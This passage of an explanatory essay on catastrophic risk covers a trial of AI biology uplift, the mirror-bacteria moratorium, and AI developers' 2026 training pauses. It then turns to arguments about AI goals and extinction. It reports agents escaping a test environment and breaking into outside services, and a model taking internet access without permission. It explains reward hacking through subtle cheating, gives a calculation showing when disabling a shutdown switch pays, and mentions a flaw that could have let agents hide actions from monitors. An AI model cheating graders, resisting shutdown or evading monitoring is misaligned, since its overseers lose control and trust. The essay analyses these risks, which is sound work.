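AI might let attackers manage without that kind of training. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience tried a series of practical biology tasks. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the core series of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent).

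With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is fairly good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about the stronger models released since, or about how much AI could help someone who already has training.

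### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can make some of the mirror versions, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. A few researchers, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, hoped eventually to build a whole mirror-image cell to learn how life works. The US National Science Foundation gave her and several colleagues a grant for such work in 2019.

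Adamala and others then looked into what a mirror bacterium might do outside a laboratory. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists, including two Nobel prizewinners, published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans. They recommended that nobody make such bacteria unless new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Adamala gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

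A germ that kills its hosts usually runs out of them, but a mirror bacterium might also live in soil and water. Like the brown tree snake on Guam, it would then not depend on its victims, which would make it a more plausible cause of extinction than anything in the Soviet arsenal. This is an inference, since nobody has made a mirror bacterium. One might starve because most natural food has the wrong handedness for it, but the scientists who wrote the warning doubt that this would stop it.

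Other institutions took up the warning quickly. In February 2025 many participants at a conference on the future of biotechnology in Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a meeting about it that June, and the University of Manchester hosted another in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. None of these actions binds any government, and in January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that countries still had no common plan.

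Some scientists think the reaction could go too far. Ting Zhu, a leading Chinese researcher on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism was still far off and that restrictions should not stop useful work on the molecules. Adamala and her colleagues had also wanted that work to continue, but the two sides may disagree about which research to restrict, because some of the tools used to study the molecules would also help to build a mirror cell.

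Restraint was unusually easy here. The warning came early, when the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody had to abandon a finished product. The influenza researchers of 2011, by contrast, had already done their experiments when the outcry began. There was also little money at stake. Unlike the prize that the rivals A and B were racing for, a mirror cell offered its makers only some prestige and perhaps a better way to produce certain drugs, which was little reason to risk their own lives. And because only a handful of groups were working towards one, they could talk to each other, whereas Soviet weapons scientists could not speak openly even to neighbouring laboratories.

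These advantages may not last. The more groups that could build a mirror cell, the more likely it is that one of them will ignore the warning. Publishing the warning also told anyone who wants humanity to end about the idea, though silence would have left other laboratories working towards the cell without knowing the danger. A few dozen scientists could begin this restraint by agreeing among themselves, but as the work becomes cheaper, governments will probably need laws and checks on suppliers to maintain it.

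## What AI developers and AI systems aim at

AI developers have far more to lose by stopping than the scientists who gave up work on mirror life, who had little to lose. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If competition can make a dangerous project impossible to stop, we should expect to see that happen with AI. AI also differs from bombs and germs because the technology itself might come to steer towards outcomes of its own, as a further layer alongside evolution, individuals, companies and states.

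### A promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more powerful. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause only when ahead does little in a close race. If three companies are a month apart, and each will pause only when it is six months ahead, none of them will pause, even if all three think the technology is dangerous.

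Huamani and Chan (2026) wrote in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump were all obstacles to a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Trump's administration did not want to lose the American lead over China, and in late September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

### What the companies held back

Even so, the two companies that talked most about slowing down did hold some work back. In July, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for scoring well on tasks, for two weeks on the latest models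 it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring its models added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them. A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore run its models about a fifth more on the same chips.

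In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access without permission. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

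On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model to improve the company's security and the model's behaviour. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. This was Anthropic's main delay, and by the company's account it did not follow an accident.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Cost, according to the company |
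|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Probably a large part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Delays to research |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A competitive cost, with no figure |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Not stated |
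| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Six weeks in a race where leads are short |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up nearly half of it. But the pauses were partial. OpenAI's August pause left most research and all its products running, and Anthropic continued smaller experiments. UA.News reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to security and safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

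Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The blog's author still believes that the company delayed something, because its October prospectus mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic also released two new models ten days before it listed its shares. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

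In the example of A and B, if only one rival was careful, it got nothing. In the real race, developers that were careful alone have fared better, at least when they paused for a few weeks.

### Whether rivals followed

By mid-September OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had also raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with it within hours. The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the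 United States seek an agreement with China.

The companies copied the inspections more readily than the delays. According to TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but neither company has given them an employee's full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

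By the companies' own explanations, none of the pauses in the table was a response to a rival's pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, observed that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

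### Asking for a law

On 30 November both companies asked for rules that would bind everyone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and requiring companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Amodei, who fears that AI could soon build its own successors without people, wanted a law that made developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Even if a model could design its successor in a day, a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period would allow about 24.

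As the competitive trap predicts, companies that would slow down if their rivals did would want a law, but so would companies that want to keep small rivals out. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can afford fixed costs that small ones cannot. A company can have both motives, and a rule that suits Anthropic could still make the race safer.

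Amodei's stated reasons for continuing to develop AI suggest that competition is only part of his motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on competition, so he would still have the other two if every rival stopped. TheZvi wants him to say outright whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

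Competition therefore explains some of what the developers do, such as Anthropic's February policy, but they also want to build the technology. When that aim has conflicted with safety, they have accepted delays of weeks or months, but neither company has abandoned the project. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, and TheZvi asks how the company would find that out in time.

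### Goals learned from scores

An AI model's own goals, to the extent that it has any, come largely from training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Like natural selection, this process keeps what succeeds, regardless of why it succeeds.

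The score may not match what the developers want. Suppose an agent doing a programming job scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and it passes 60 per cent of the time when it works honestly. If it cheats, it scores 1 when the grader misses the cheating and −1 when the grader catches it.

| What the agent does | Chance that the grader catches it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | – | 0.6 |
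| Crude cheating | 50% | 0 |
| Subtle cheating | 5% | 0.9 |

Training will remove crude cheating, but it will favour subtle cheating over honest work. Developers call this reward hacking. Better graders help, but each improvement also favours any cheating the graders still miss.

Even a perfect score may not show what the model is trying to do, because different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level rather than get the coin, and both goals had always earned the same reward during training.

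METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. If so, they broke in as a means to that end and had nothing against Hugging Face. By Bratman's tests, they intended the break-in (in whatever sense a program can intend anything), but the harm to the company was a side effect. The incident is good evidence that capable systems can do real harm without malice, but very weak evidence about extinction, since the agents broke into computers and people found out and stopped them.

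### Reasons to stay switched on

An AI system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it does not value its own existence. Suppose it would complete its task with probability p if it kept running, but there is a chance s that somebody switches it off first. Its chance of success is then p(1 − s). If it disables the switch, there is a chance d that people catch it and stop it for good, so its chance of success is p(1 − d). Resisting shutdown therefore makes success more likely whenever d is smaller than s.

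Because p cancels out, the comparison is the same whether the task is curing malaria or counting paper clips, and however hard the task is. If p is 80 per cent, s is 25 per cent and d is 10 per cent, disabling the switch raises the chance of success from 60 to 72 per cent. Money and computing power are similarly useful because they help with almost any task. This is the instrumental convergence that the Lethal Reality Hypothesis has to explain away, and it gives a machine a reason to resist people just as it gives people a reason to protect civilisation.

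The calculation assumes a system whose only goal is to finish its task. A system that also gave enough weight to obeying its operators would let them switch it off, and one whose task took ten seconds would rarely have time to do anything else. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that resources and continued operation may help some systems achieve their goals, but deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

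### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this reasoning much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose or read the goals that result, so a system far more capable than people would probably pursue goals nobody intended. They compare this with how evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories.

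Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very few of the things such a system might want would be best achieved by keeping people alive and well, and that it would be clever enough to win any conflict with them. People would die as a side effect of its using the land, materials and energy they depend on, for instance if waste heat from its factories made the Earth too hot to live on. They also think it might kill people to stop them from building a rival system, in which case the deaths would be a means to an end. They want governments to ban the development of such systems worldwide.

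Amodei has objected that arguments of this kind assume a system with one narrow goal, whereas real models have many motives. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong forum discussion, replies that the single-minded behaviour is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. In the commenter's view, even a complicated mixture of goals could make a capable enough system ruthless. Observing today's models cannot settle this, because nobody has seen how a system with such a mixture behaves when people can no longer interfere with it.

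Another reply is that an AI system would give up very little by sparing humanity. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could build in space might leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a billionaire with $170 billion will not hand you $77 because it is the same fraction of his wealth. He is right that even a loss this small gives a system that cares nothing about people a reason not to spare them. But even a very slight concern for people would outweigh that reason, and a model that learned from human writing might well have that much. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a slight concern for something resembling people need not keep actual people alive.

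They also argue that developers would have only one chance, because the first failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. OpenAI's response to the July break-in suggests that developers can learn from weaker systems first. The main question is whether those lessons still apply when a system becomes strong enough to defeat the people testing it. The claim that training can produce unintended goals has the best evidence of any step in the argument. The later steps concern systems that do not exist yet.

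Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers some simpler replies. One is that people won't build systems with goals of their own, but he thinks companies will because agents make money. Another is that people won't give machines much power. He answers that they already have, and cites the Soviet retaliation system Perimeter, though its designers left the final decision to officers in a bunker. A third is that people could switch the systems off. Nielsen compares this to switching off Facebook, which would be hard even if Facebook were bad for society, because so many people and interests depend on it.

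### Selection among AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the goals that one training process might produce, while Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, worries about competition among many AI systems. Selection could easily act on these systems, because companies adapt agents to different jobs, copy the designs that work and drop the rest.

Hendrycks argues that this would favour selfish agents, meaning those that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Suppose one company tells its agents not to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can also make money illegally, so it will tend to earn more. Other companies then copy it or lose business. Agents that deceive their supervisors or make themselves hard to switch off could spread in the same way, even if nobody set out to build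 them.

Selection of this kind acts once per generation, so it could be very fast if generations are short. Suppose 1 per cent of agents follow the looser rule, and their numbers grow 2 per cent faster than the others' in each generation. They will be half of all agents after about 232 generations. That takes about 19 years with a new generation every month, but less than eight months with a new generation every day. If fines reduce those agents' growth by more than their 2 per cent advantage, their share will shrink, so governments can reverse the selection if they can detect the behaviour it favours.

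People also choose which systems to copy, much as breeders chose the tamest dogs. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its limits, and so selected against the kind of trait that worries Hendrycks. But developers can only reject traits that their tests detect, and those tests would have missed the subtle cheating in the earlier example.

Hendrycks's deeper concern is that people may stop choosing which AI systems to build. If AI systems design their successors, human preferences will matter less with each generation. AI systems would then be a separate layer, with selection acting on them as it acts on companies. At present, developers decide which models to train, copy and delete. Amodei's waiting period is an attempt to keep those decisions with people.

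Extinction is not an aim in this argument. Selection would favour systems that spread, and human deaths would help them spread only if people competed with them for resources or tried to stop them. *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming selfish systems, since people could lose control even if every system obeyed its owner.

### The danger of obedient systems

Nielsen thinks the main danger of AI is the power it gives to whoever uses it, and that the debate about disobedient machines misses this. Understanding nature deeply enough to cure diseases also makes it easier to build weapons. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and much of medicine, but also helped produce the atomic bomb. Advanced AI might speed up science so much that somebody discovers a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of such a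 recipe yet, and there may not be one.

An obedient AI would not protect against extinction, because it would also obey someone who wanted everyone dead. Even if very few people want that, the danger is real if AI gives 100 million people the means to do it (see the earlier figures on motive and means). In that case a person would be aiming at extinction, and the developer would have contributed to it as a side effect of selling a useful product.

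Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that this will last. Armed forces and other groups will want models without such limits, and people can often remove the limits from a model they can modify. He also argues that making AI obedient speeds up its development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that Paul Christiano and others developed partly for safety, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular. That success helped to start the current AI race. Nielsen fears that many people working on this kind of safety at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely.

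Nielsen's case is strongest against the idea that obedient AI is enough. It doesn't show that obedience is unimportant, and he accepts that keeping control of AI might well be helpful. Obedient systems could also help governments detect attacks and develop vaccines, and far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Nielsen replies that attack can be much easier than defence, as it is with nuclear weapons. He admits he doesn't know what to do instead, but suggests strengthening institutions outside the AI companies, which have little commercial reason to pay for this work.

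### From an accident to an extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route from dangerous AI to human extinction into steps that each need their own evidence. A hazardous process involving AI has to affect the real world, its effects have to spread widely, and people have to fail to stop them before they become a catastrophe for civilisation. Efforts to survive or recover then have to fail as well. The process could start with a disobedient system, a malicious user, a careless organisation or a race between developers, none of which requires a machine that hates people.

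The first of these steps happened in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the effects also spread somewhat. But people stopped them long before they threatened anyone's survival.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent loss of human control, since people could remain alive in either case. An argument that humans will go extinct has to explain why nobody survives anywhere, although people live in many places and conditions. They do not estimate how likely this is. If there were six steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing them all would be about 1.6 per cent, rising to about 53 per cent if each step had a 90 per cent chance.

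Splitting an argument into steps can also make the danger look smaller than it is, because one cause may defeat several safeguards at once. Unlike the smallpox virus, a capable AI system could plan against the people trying to stop it and might pursue survivors as long as they could interfere with it.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them. There is no agreed unit for measuring either, and a growing gap does not prove that control has failed. A pause narrows the gap only if people use it to improve control. OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September to find and fix several weaknesses in its defences. On 22 October the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.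 OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
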